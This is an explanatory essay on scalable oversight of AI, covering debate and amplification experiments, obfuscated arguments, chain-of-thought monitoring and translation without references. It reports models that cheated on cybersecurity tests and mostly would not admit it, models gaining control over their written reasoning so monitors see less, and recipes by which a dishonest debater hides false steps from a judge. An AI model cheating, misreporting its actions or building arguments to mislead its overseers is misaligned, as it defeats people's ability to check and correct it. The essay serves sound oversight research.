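# Supervising AI beliefs that rest on learned patterns rather than explicit derivations

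## Knowing by derivation and knowing by pattern

Developers of AI models need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, both to train a model and to decide whether to rely on it. For easy tasks, a person can judge the answer by looking at it. For a long proof or a medical forecast, the overseer (the person, or person helped by AI, who must judge whether a model's answer is good) may know much less than the model does. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, and several of its best-known methods break the justification for an answer into steps small enough for a person to check. These methods are hard to apply when a model is right about something but has no steps to show, because training gave it only a pattern that fits the data.

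In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, traced this problem to a difference between kinds of knowledge. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning about implications, as in logic and computation. The other is learning and generalising from data, which includes pattern matching and Bayesian updating (revising probabilities as evidence arrives). They did not try to prove this hypothesis, but everyday examples are easy to find.

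When a shopkeeper adds up twenty prices, anyone who doubts the total can redo the additions without having to trust the shopkeeper. The total rests on an explicit derivation, a chain of separately checkable steps that leads to a conclusion. A radiologist who glances at a chest scan and thinks that a shadow is probably a tumour has a pattern-based belief, which she holds because she learned a regularity from data, not because she followed a chain of steps. Asked why, she mentions the shadow's ragged edge, but plenty of harmless shadows have ragged edges, and her judgement came instead from a resemblance to thousands of earlier scans whose outcomes she came to know. A colleague therefore cannot redo her reasoning and can at most look up how often she has been right.

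Most real beliefs mix the two. The radiologist also reasons explicitly, for instance that a shadow which shrank within two weeks is more likely an infection. An engineer's load calculation is a derivation, but it relies on measurements of the steel's strength. So we can ask of any belief how much of its support someone could write out for an outsider. Barnes and Christiano suspected that it is often little. They thought human experts are justified in 90% confidence far more often than they could, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that earns 90% confidence and that a layperson could verify at every step. Experts think with concepts that make their arguments compact, and they may trust those concepts because of experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. Barnes and Christiano had watched many debates between humans, but this was their estimate and they did not measure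 it.

### Ten thousand weak reasons

A little probability theory shows how a belief can be well founded and still have no short argument. The prior is how plausible someone judges a hypothesis to be before considering the data. The likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing that by how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were false gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

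posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, and 10,000 observations each favour it by 1.001 to 1. An observation has this ratio if, for example, its probability is 50.05% when the hypothesis is true and 50% when it is false. If the observations are independent, their ratios multiply.

| Observations the judge takes into account | Combined odds for the hypothesis | Judge's probability, starting from 50% |
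|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 to 1 | 50.02% |
| 100 | 1.105 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

Someone who has absorbed all 10,000 observations can justifiably be nearly certain. A judge who looks at one of them learns almost nothing, and a judge who looks at a hundred is still close to guessing. Selecting the best hundred doesn't help, because all the observations are equally weak.

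A short argument for the hypothesis would be "10,000 independent observations, each favouring the hypothesis by 1.001 to 1." It depends on both the ratio and the independence of the observations, and a judge cannot test either by looking at a few cases. An observation with a ratio of 0.999 looks just like one with a ratio of 1.001, yet 10,000 observations at 0.999 would count about 22,000 to 1 against the hypothesis. Similarly, if the observations come in batches of ten, and nine in each batch merely repeat the tenth, there are only 1,000 separate pieces of evidence and the odds fall to 2.7 to 1.

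The prior matters too. If the hypothesis had started at one in a million, the same 10,000 observations would raise its probability to only about 2%. Training an AI model combines the prior and the evidence into a very large set of numerical weights, with no separate record of how each observation changed them or how plausible the pattern was to begin with.

Odds of 22,000 to 1 describe how well a pattern holds in cases like those that supplied the evidence, and it may hold less well in others. A radiologist who trained on one hospital's machines may misread scans at a hospital with different scanners or much younger patients. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Such a shift can also make a derivation's premises false, but an overseer can read those premises and ask whether they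 still hold, whereas nobody has a list of what a pattern-based belief depends on.

### How debate and amplification supervise a model

Debate and amplification are two methods for overseeing a model that knows more than its overseer. Christiano came up with amplification, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked with him, came up with debate. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes explained both methods using the question of where to go on holiday.

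Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions that are easy enough for a human, or a model imitating one, to answer. The holidaymaker asks which climates suit them, what the flights cost and whether their passport is ready, and hands each subquestion to a copy of themselves, who may split it again. The result is a tree of questions with small tasks at the bottom. These copies don't exist, so developers train models to stand in for them, working in rounds. They first train a model to imitate the person on small tasks. The person then tackles larger questions with that model's help, and the developers train a second model to imitate the two working together. After enough rounds, a single model should answer as the whole tree would.

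Debate uses the same kind of tree but follows only one path through it. Two copies of a model each propose a destination and attack the other's case. One objects that the passport will not arrive in time. The other replies that an express passport service costs less than the more expensive flight to the rival destination. They continue until they reach a point a human judge can check, and the judge decides which copy earns the reward. To save labour, developers can train another model to imitate the judges, but they must keep updating it as the debates improve.

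Barnes cautioned that winning a single debate is evidence for an answer only if the loser raised the objections a good opponent would have raised. The method relies on training over many debates, in the hope that this yields a model that gives correct answers. It is meant only to draw out what a model knows, so that if a plan has a consequence people would dislike, the rival copy should bring it up. It does not help when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, as with a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what a cliff is.

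Both methods assume that a hard question can be broken into a tree of smaller tasks, that a person can judge the tasks at the bottom, and that correct answers there combine into a correct answer at the top. Debate also assumes that an opponent can find a flaw if the tree contains one. Otherwise, one sound path gives the judge little evidence about the rest of the tree. This last assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate, even when every step is written out. Pattern-based beliefs cause a problem earlier, at the decomposition itself, because they would need an enormous tree whose bottom tasks people do badly.

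In a debate over the 10,000 observations, the honest copy asserts the hypothesis, its opponent denies it, and they narrow the dispute to one observation. The judge agrees that it slightly favours the hypothesis and ends up 50.02% confident in it. The honest copy has been right throughout but has barely moved the judge. Amplification does better in principle. A hundred assistants could take a hundred observations each and report odds of 1.105 to 1, and someone at the top could multiply the reports to recover the full odds of 22,000 to 1. But each assistant would have to tell a ratio of 1.001 from one of 0.999 by inspection. A consistent error of one part in a thousand, far too small for a person to notice, would cancel all the evidence, and an error of two parts in a thousand would reverse the conclusion. Real training sets are also vastly larger than 10,000 items.

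On AXRP, Barnes described this awkward kind of knowledge as a claim that "this heuristic worked on all the training data I've seen" (the likelihood) and that it seems reasonable beforehand (the prior). To check the likelihood inside a debate, the judge would have to go back through the training data every time a question of this kind came up. Barnes thought debate works badly for such knowledge, or is at least extremely inefficient, and the amount of repeated work supports her view.

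Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short enough to check. They saw two ways to supervise models that make such decisions. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or they could find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data without verifying it in each case.

### Stated reasons and real ones

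A current model asked why it believes something will nearly always give a fluent explanation, but nothing ties that explanation to whatever produced the answer. The model generates both as text, and its training favoured text that people found convincing. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that when nobody has the true answer to compare with, almost any scheme of incentives is likely to reward what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model believes to be best. In the extreme case, the result is a human simulator, a model that reports what a human would believe rather than what it has worked out itself.

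Barnes and Christiano considered catching dishonest answers by checking whether a model's argument matches how it reached its conclusion, and saw that this fails because honest answers can show the same mismatch. An honest debater may have reached a conclusion through shortcuts and instincts. In front of a judge, it must either defend those instincts or give a longer argument that avoids them, and the longer argument is then not the reason it holds the belief. The radiologist who cites the ragged edge is not lying either, though she is in the same position.

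Models also give poor accounts of their own actions, which are much easier to verify than their reasons. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Those that did acknowledge what they had done often described it as allowed, which AISI thought might reflect genuine misunderstanding. Testers could check the models' answers against a record of what they had done, but no such record exists for the sources of a pattern-based belief.

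Developers have had a partial substitute in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives overseers something in human language to read, but warned that the check is imperfect and fragile. Measurements in *Monitoring Monitorability* broadly supported them. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains were typically easier to monitor.

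However, reading a model's steps does not establish why it gave its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between "process", the steps a model took, such as whether it applied a certain theorem, and "influence", the reasons it gave the answer it did. A transcript can describe the process accurately without showing what influenced the answer. For example, a model might work through a patient's symptoms in good order while a regularity it never mentions sways its diagnosis. As the paper's title indicates, monitoring can fail even on tasks where the model needs its written reasoning.

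### Answers without visible working

Even this partial check has been getting weaker. The property at stake is usually called monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

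In one of the measurements, testers had models solve mathematics problems without writing any steps, and graded each problem by the time a strong competition student would need for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed about 6 minutes at most. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, but they differ nearly sevenfold. The Stack quoted the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that Astra also has greater control over what appears in the reasoning it does write.

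An answer without written steps is not necessarily a pattern-based belief. Astra may well carry out something like a derivation internally without writing it down. This matters less in mathematics, because an overseer can ask for a proof afterwards and check it, however the model found the answer. With a forecast or a diagnosis, the overseer has no such proof to check, and cannot tell from the answer alone whether it rests on unwritten steps or only on a learned regularity.

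Researchers partly understand why this is happening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how the stages of building a model affect how well it reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text that other models wrote can both increase that control. Reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts text better, and so has a better grasp of the regularities in its data. The team called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

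Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters much the same in September. OpenAI also said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company had not intended this. The perplexity result makes that easy to believe. The first and largest stage of training aims entirely at predicting text better, so merely by succeeding at that stage, a developer can end up with a model that answers without showing its steps.

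## Human debates on physics problems and the failure of step-by-step checking

Barnes and Christiano wrote about the two kinds of knowledge after about eighteen months of experiments in which people, standing in for AI models, debated physics puzzles. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed debate as a way to train models. The OpenAI team wanted to know whether it favours honesty when the debaters know far more than the judge. Human experts could help answer that because their incentives are similar to those of AI debaters. A physicist paid for how good an answer looks to a layperson can get away with lazy and wrong answers.

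### Physics puzzles before lay judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their work in the second half of 2019. They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into the same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. In the debates, one debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

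Free-text debates fell well short of this. In one, the honest debater asked whether the level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably get the answer right.

Many of the judges the team hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team began to screen them. Judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which left people who could follow an argument but did not already know the subject. By August 2020, judges had five minutes to assess the final round of a debate. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes then advertised for outsiders who were good at physics and deception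 to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters.

The choice of questions affects what the experiments can tell us about pattern-based beliefs. Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a question about slinkies, the toy springs, because videos show what a slinky does but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is having seen the thing happen, so they avoided such questions. This excluded the purest pattern-based beliefs from the start and left questions that a debater could answer by understanding the problem.

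### Changing the rules

The team ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win or force a draw, and changed the rules to block them.

| What went wrong | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| A debater dodged questions and steered away from the weak part of an argument | Debaters state short claims and objections, and the next round deals with only one disputed claim |
| Each claim was true, but together they misled | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
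| A debater changed the meaning of a phrase to suit the moment | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement |
| A debater kept returning to the same pointless question | Choosing the next branch costs a small part of the debater's score |
| A debater gained by overstating a probability | A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |
| An honest debater knew that two claims could not both be true, but not which was false | Debaters give the probability of the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |

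The saved copy, which the team called cross-examination, deals with a trick from the iceberg debates. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg", using whichever suited the step under attack. If it means the ice alone, the ice does sink lower, but the total displacement need not increase. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow, but its displacement doesn't increase.

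Under cross-examination, the honest debater asks the saved copy which meaning it intended. The copy does not know which step is in dispute, so it has to pick a meaning. The honest debater then attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If several copies answer differently, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had people replay the debate from an earlier point, or suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

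The scoring change removes an incentive to be overconfident. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the amended rules, debaters try to maximise an expected score that punishes overconfidence, rather than win as often as possible.

Debaters can pay to choose which branch of an argument to examine, which is meant to make use of what they know. When two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can only guess whose argument to examine. On AXRP, Barnes explained that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay several times to steer towards it, expose it, and win back more than they paid. A dishonest debater who pays to search a sound argument never finds a mistake and loses the money. The payments only help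 if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

That condition had already failed in one of the 2019 debates. Barnes was arguing both sides of a problem about how far water squirts from two pipes, and believed that without friction the distances must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so its water went further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

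A judge might well have preferred the perpetual-motion argument. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that preference, because debate is supposed to spare the judge from weighing two large arguments against each other. They expected such weighing to work badly in fields the judge does not understand.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater could often construct such an obfuscated argument on purpose, by hiding a few false steps among many true ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater would say the same about a long, sound argument.

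They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can show with a standard test that it is not prime, but in 2020 nobody knew its factors. The honest debater says that it has factors, and backs this up with the test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X and makes two claims:

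1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but X is chosen so that either could be the false one. Always knowing which claim to attack would be as hard as factoring the number, because a debater who could do so would find a factor after halving the range about a thousand times. The rule on conditional probabilities lets the honest debater state that the claims cannot both be true. But the debate has to end at a step the judge can check, such as whether some tiny range contains a factor, and the honest debater does not know which range to choose. The dishonest debater can say that the proof of the test must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, all of them will probably be correct.

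Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate. Checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring RSA-2048, and the honest debater may be able to convince the judge of this. The opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there is none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean very little. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that rest on a notoriously hard computation. The example shows how a flaw can be hard to find, but it does not show that judges would be fooled.

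### A recipe from formal logic

In a second example, which does not depend on factoring, a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". The implication is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, either A is true and the implication is false, or A is false and the implication is true, so exactly one of the two assertions is false.

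The debater can then defend A in a similar way, with another statement B that is as likely to be true as false. The new assertions are "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, the first is false when B is true and the second is false when B is false, so exactly one is false. The debater can defend every assertion this way, including the implications, with a new statement each time. Every round doubles the number of assertions, but at most one of them is false.

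| Rounds of splitting | Final assertions | Chance that 100 random checks include the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 7 | 128 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.01% |

After ten rounds, a judge who wanted a 90% chance of finding the false assertion would have to check 922 of the 1,024 assertions. In an actual debate the judge sees only one path, so an honest debater who guesses at each split will reach the false assertion once in 1,024 debates on average. Stating probabilities hardly helps, because the honest debater can say only that each assertion is 99.9% likely to be true, and the judge would have to distinguish that from 100% to side with the honest debater.

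A judge might reject assertions like "if B implies A, then A" just because they look odd, so Barnes and Christiano gave a version of the recipe for ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge grants it, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. If the debater is lucky, some subclaim along the way is true and easy to defend. Otherwise the debater has accumulated many false but relevant assumptions, from which it is not hard to derive a false conclusion.

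### What the physics trees show

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. Their 2020 report includes worked argument trees for three of them (the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string) but doesn't give judges' success rates, either overall or against obfuscated arguments. They saw no way to find the flaw in the dishonest trees except by going through every claim.

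The honest trees were unwieldy too. Two of them had reached around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument complete. At the ends of their branches, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the team thought was probably unreasonable. In another honest tree, for a problem about three icebergs, more than 20 claims led to only one point that a judge could decide directly. Even so, the honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had ended at one particular claim, because they lacked a suitable quotation from Wikipedia.

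This evidence is suggestive but limited. On AXRP, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could become good at it with practice. A reader of the 2020 report asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, and they had not done so systematically. The puzzles are also meant to be confusing, so a debater who can solve one by a familiar route may be unable to judge an unfamiliar route. A specialist with a few weeks' practice might find flaws that these debaters missed.

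Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went further in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They pointed out that obfuscation had arisen naturally in the experiments, and suggested that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The Bernoulli debate fits this, since Barnes seems to have found the difficulty by accident, but a handful of debate trees is too few to show how often it would happen.

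### Energy or forces

An expert who cannot find the flaw in an opponent's argument often still has a good idea, from experience, that something is wrong with the approach. For the honest debater to win against an obfuscated argument, the judge must accept that a flaw in the honest argument would have been easy to find, so that the opponent's failure to point one out is evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano noted that the honest debater may know a flaw would have been easy to find and still be unable to convince the judge, because the knowledge is an intuition from seeing many examples.

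Barnes described such a dispute on AXRP. One debater says that you are more likely to solve a physics problem correctly by using conservation of energy than by adding up all the forces. The debater has no logical argument for this, but has tried many problems and found that the energy method worked better. The other debater replies that they have also tried many problems, and found that forces worked better.

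In principle, debate has a procedure for checking a claim about how well the energy method did on past problems. The first debater states how well it did on each half of the problems. If the overall claim is false, at least one of these figures is false, and the opponent challenges it. The debaters then split that half in the same way and repeat. With a million past problems, 20 halvings lead to a single problem that the judge can check.

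But to choose the right half each time, the opponent must remember how the method did on each part of the data. Barnes thought it completely unreasonable to expect this, since a model that learns efficiently keeps no such record. An honest opponent is then like the debater facing RSA-2048, sure that the total is wrong but with no idea which part to attack. The only remaining option is to go back to the training data, which takes a lot of work.

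An example from Barnes and colleagues shows that a heuristic can be quite accurate and still fail to locate an error. Two debaters can count the items in small intervals exactly but can only estimate the number in large ones. Both know the true total for one very large interval. The dishonest debater overstates it by, say, 8 items and spreads the excess over the two halves so that neither differs much from the estimate. With each further split, the excess in each part shrinks along with the uncertainty in the estimates. The honest debater knows the total is false but can't tell from the estimates which part contains an error, and so has to guess at every split. After ten splits there are 1,024 small intervals, with perhaps eight wrong counts among them, so the honest debater reaches a wrong count in only about one in 128 debates.

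Barnes had some hope that models would do better than people at explaining their reasoning. Humans may discard their reasoning because they have seldom needed it afterwards, whereas debate would reward a model for reasoning in ways it can explain. That could make a model's deliberations easier to follow, but it would not by itself recover the evidence for a heuristic learned from millions of training examples. Barnes concluded that debate needed another component. The candidate was "learning the prior", in which people go through the data once and record what they learn in a form they can question later.

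### The mathematical hope and its retreat

Before these results, the case for debate rested partly on a comparison with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A "polynomial" amount of work grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, and theorists treat it as feasible. An "exponential" amount doubles with each small increase in size. For a problem of size 100, a cubic method takes a million steps, while an exponential method might take 2^100, which is more than 10^30.

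| Class | What it contains, in plain words | How it relates to debate |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | What the judge can do alone |
| MA | Problems where a "yes" has a proof short enough to write out, which a checker can verify using coin flips, with a small chance of error | The limit when the debaters have only polynomial time |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | What the original debate covers with unlimited debaters |
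| NEXP | Problems where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long | What debate with cross-examination covers with unlimited debaters |

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, supplies a proof, and Arthur, who has ordinary computing power and can flip coins, checks it.

Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching one debate between perfect debaters. A board game works in much the same way. Working out who wins from a given position can mean exploring more lines of play than anyone could list, but a spectator who knows the rules can learn the answer by watching two perfect players play one game from that position.

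Cross-examination extended this to much larger arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater lies about the result of a computation that runs for an exponential number of steps. The debaters can repeatedly halve the computation until they reach the single wrong step, if the judge can read a full description of the computer's memory at each halfway point. But if the memory is too large to describe, the dishonest debater can be vague about it and adjust the details later. With cross-examination, an honest opponent can hold the dishonest debater to a single version by asking saved copies of that debater about the memory one bit at a time. The team took this as a sign that debate could reward the right answer whenever it had some argument that people could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was exponentially long.

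Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the faulty half. Nobody expected this of real models, but researchers hoped that a model's learned representations would act as a shortcut, letting it solve problems that would be exponentially large in human terms and unpack only the parts the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a complete argument that the debaters could have written out.

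Shortcuts are part of the difficulty. A model may answer a question quickly because it has learned rich concepts for the subject, but those concepts do not help it find the flaw in a dishonest argument that uses different ones. There may be another argument in which the model would notice any mistake, but it still has to convince the judge that it would.

### The same failure in amplification

Amplification can fail in much the same way as debate, even though it has no opponent to write a misleading argument. In the discussion beneath their report, Barnes and Christiano's team said that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. Without unpacking the whole tree of questions, an overseer cannot always distinguish such a decomposition, with a wrong answer at the top, from a good one with a right answer.

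In the logic recipe, suppose a model splits a question into the 1,024 assertions and answers "true" to each. It is right 1,023 times, or 99.9% of the time, and anyone who samples its work will probably be impressed. The person at the top combines the answers correctly but wrongly concludes that F is true. Small tasks and accurate workers do not guarantee a correct result when a single error can reverse it.

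### Possible ways out

The reader who had asked about other experts also suggested letting the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work, because the grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist who has worked on many problems may feel that one approach will turn out messy and another clean. The new debate would be about whether that feeling is right, so the judge would again have to decide between energy and forces. The dishonest argument can succeed even if it looks unsound to the expert, as long as the expert cannot explain to the judge what is wrong with it.

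Barnes said on AXRP that she might find it fishy if someone in a mechanics debate avoided the simpler energy argument, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looks like in quantum physics. A judge's suspicion is thus most useful in fields the judge already knows, where debate is least necessary.

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, in language the judge understands. The honest debater could then quote any unsupported statement, and the opponent would have to point to the sentences that support it. The team accepted that this works, and one member said it was close to how they would expect to run debate in practice. But the work required grows with the length of the argument, so the method can only handle problems in MA. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a 2024 protocol with this limitation, using the example of a model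 that writes software, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method also doesn't help when a debater holds a belief but has no argument to write out.

More recent experiments give debate some support in fields where answers are easy to check, although they do not test obfuscation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, had one AI model propose a solution to a coding, logic or mathematics problem and another criticise it, then had a weaker model judge the solution. Compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer, debate improved the verdicts in five of eight pairings of task and models. It raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on logic puzzles and by 7.6 in the best coding pairing.

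A single opening speech by the critic worked as well as a debate with rebuttals, so these gains did not come from tracing an argument down to a small disputed step. The judges also relied heavily on the critic. In one pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues thought the judges were probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so no debater had to defend a known falsehood. The team was unsure whether the results would carry over to fuzzier tasks.

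Obfuscated arguments remain a problem for theorists as well. *AI safety via debate* now has several successors, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists ways to avoid such arguments as an area of active research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, treats them as the main way debate could fail to reach the verdict that a full examination would. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes them as a major obstacle that later work has overcome only for some problems.

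That later work takes up a possibility Barnes and Christiano had already mentioned, trusting only arguments that are small or robust. An argument is robust if it goes wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least 5% of the steps beneath it are false. Then, when it does fail, 100 random checks will find a false step more than 99% of the time, however large the argument is. Prover-estimator debate builds on a related requirement, that small changes in the probabilities of the parts should not overturn the conclusion.

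Many pattern-based beliefs would change little if a small share of the observations behind them pointed the other way. In the earlier example, reversing 100 of the 10,000 weak observations would lower the combined odds only from about 22,000 to 1 to about 18,000 to 1. But random checks help only if the judge can recognise a false step on sight, which is impossible with observations this weak.

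## Translating a language that no human can check

In the example of the 10,000 weak observations, the judge could read each observation. In 2020 Christiano described a case in which people cannot read the evidence at all. Developers train a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon text, with no translations between the two. Klingon here stands for an alien language that no human speaks. The model learns to continue a text fluently in either language. To predict what comes next in a Klingon story, it presumably has to keep track of who is doing what, so it seems to have what it needs to tell the same story in English. Christiano asked how anyone could train it to translate as well as it can.

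A good answer can include explanations as well as translations, because some Klingon expressions will have no English equivalent and the model will be unsure of others. For example, the model might say that a word names a small animal most Klingons know, perhaps a kind of frog. But nobody can tell such an explanation from a confident invention, so nobody knows which to reward.

### How a whole corpus supports one word

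Text alone can reveal a surprising amount about what words mean. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three Welsh sentences and four English ones: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only one sentence in each language uses the same noun twice, which suggests that *siarc* means "shark". The other words can then be matched, *eog* with "salmon" and *bennog* with "herring".

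We can see how fragile this is by trying a wrong dictionary that moves every animal one step down the food chain.

| Welsh sentence | Correct dictionary | Shifted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat salmon | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring | herring eat mysidacea |
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat sharks | salmon eat salmon |

Only the last line counts against the shifted dictionary, which translates it as "salmon eat salmon", and that is not among the English sentences. Without that line, both dictionaries would fit equally well. So the evidence that *eog* means salmon rather than herring comes from a sentence that does not contain *eog*.

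In a real corpus, millions of sentences constrain each other's translations. Most are weak evidence about any one word, and nobody can use a sentence as evidence about one word without assuming something about the others. The dictionary is supported by how plausible it makes the corpus as a whole. A patient judge could check every step of an obfuscated argument, because the steps are in a language the judge understands. But the judge cannot read Klingon, and since training leaves no record of the evidence, there may be no human-readable argument for the model's translation at any length. Linguists who spent years on the corpus might construct one, but it would be their own and might support much less than the model has learned.

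Goldwasser and colleagues also studied when the puzzle has a single solution. They defined a correct translation as the one a hypothetical mermaid, fluent in both English and the animals' language, would give. Their method picks the translator whose output is most plausible as English. In a simplified model, each language is a network of facts like "sharks eat salmon". The error is then, up to a constant factor, at most

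log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of concepts in English, r the number in the other language, d the average number of facts per concept, α the agreement between the two sets of facts, and m the number of sentences available for translation. More sentences shrink the second term but not the first, because they cannot be used to tell apart two dictionaries that fit the facts equally well. A richer language can make it possible to tell them apart, because it has more facts per concept. If the agreement halves, each concept needs four times as many facts to keep the first term the same.

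This gives some support to the idea that a model could work out what Klingon means, though the setting is much simpler than any real language. It does not help anyone check whether a particular model has done so, because only the mermaid could measure the error.

### What the obvious remedies reward

Developers often train models by having people compare two answers and rewarding the one they prefer. A rater who knows no Klingon can compare only the English, so the reward goes to whichever version reads better. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) prints three English texts offered as translations of one passage in Santali, a language with little training data. One is about the Sarna religion, one about a railway line in the city of Patna, and one about children and wild animals. Without a reference translation, a reader cannot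 tell which are invented.

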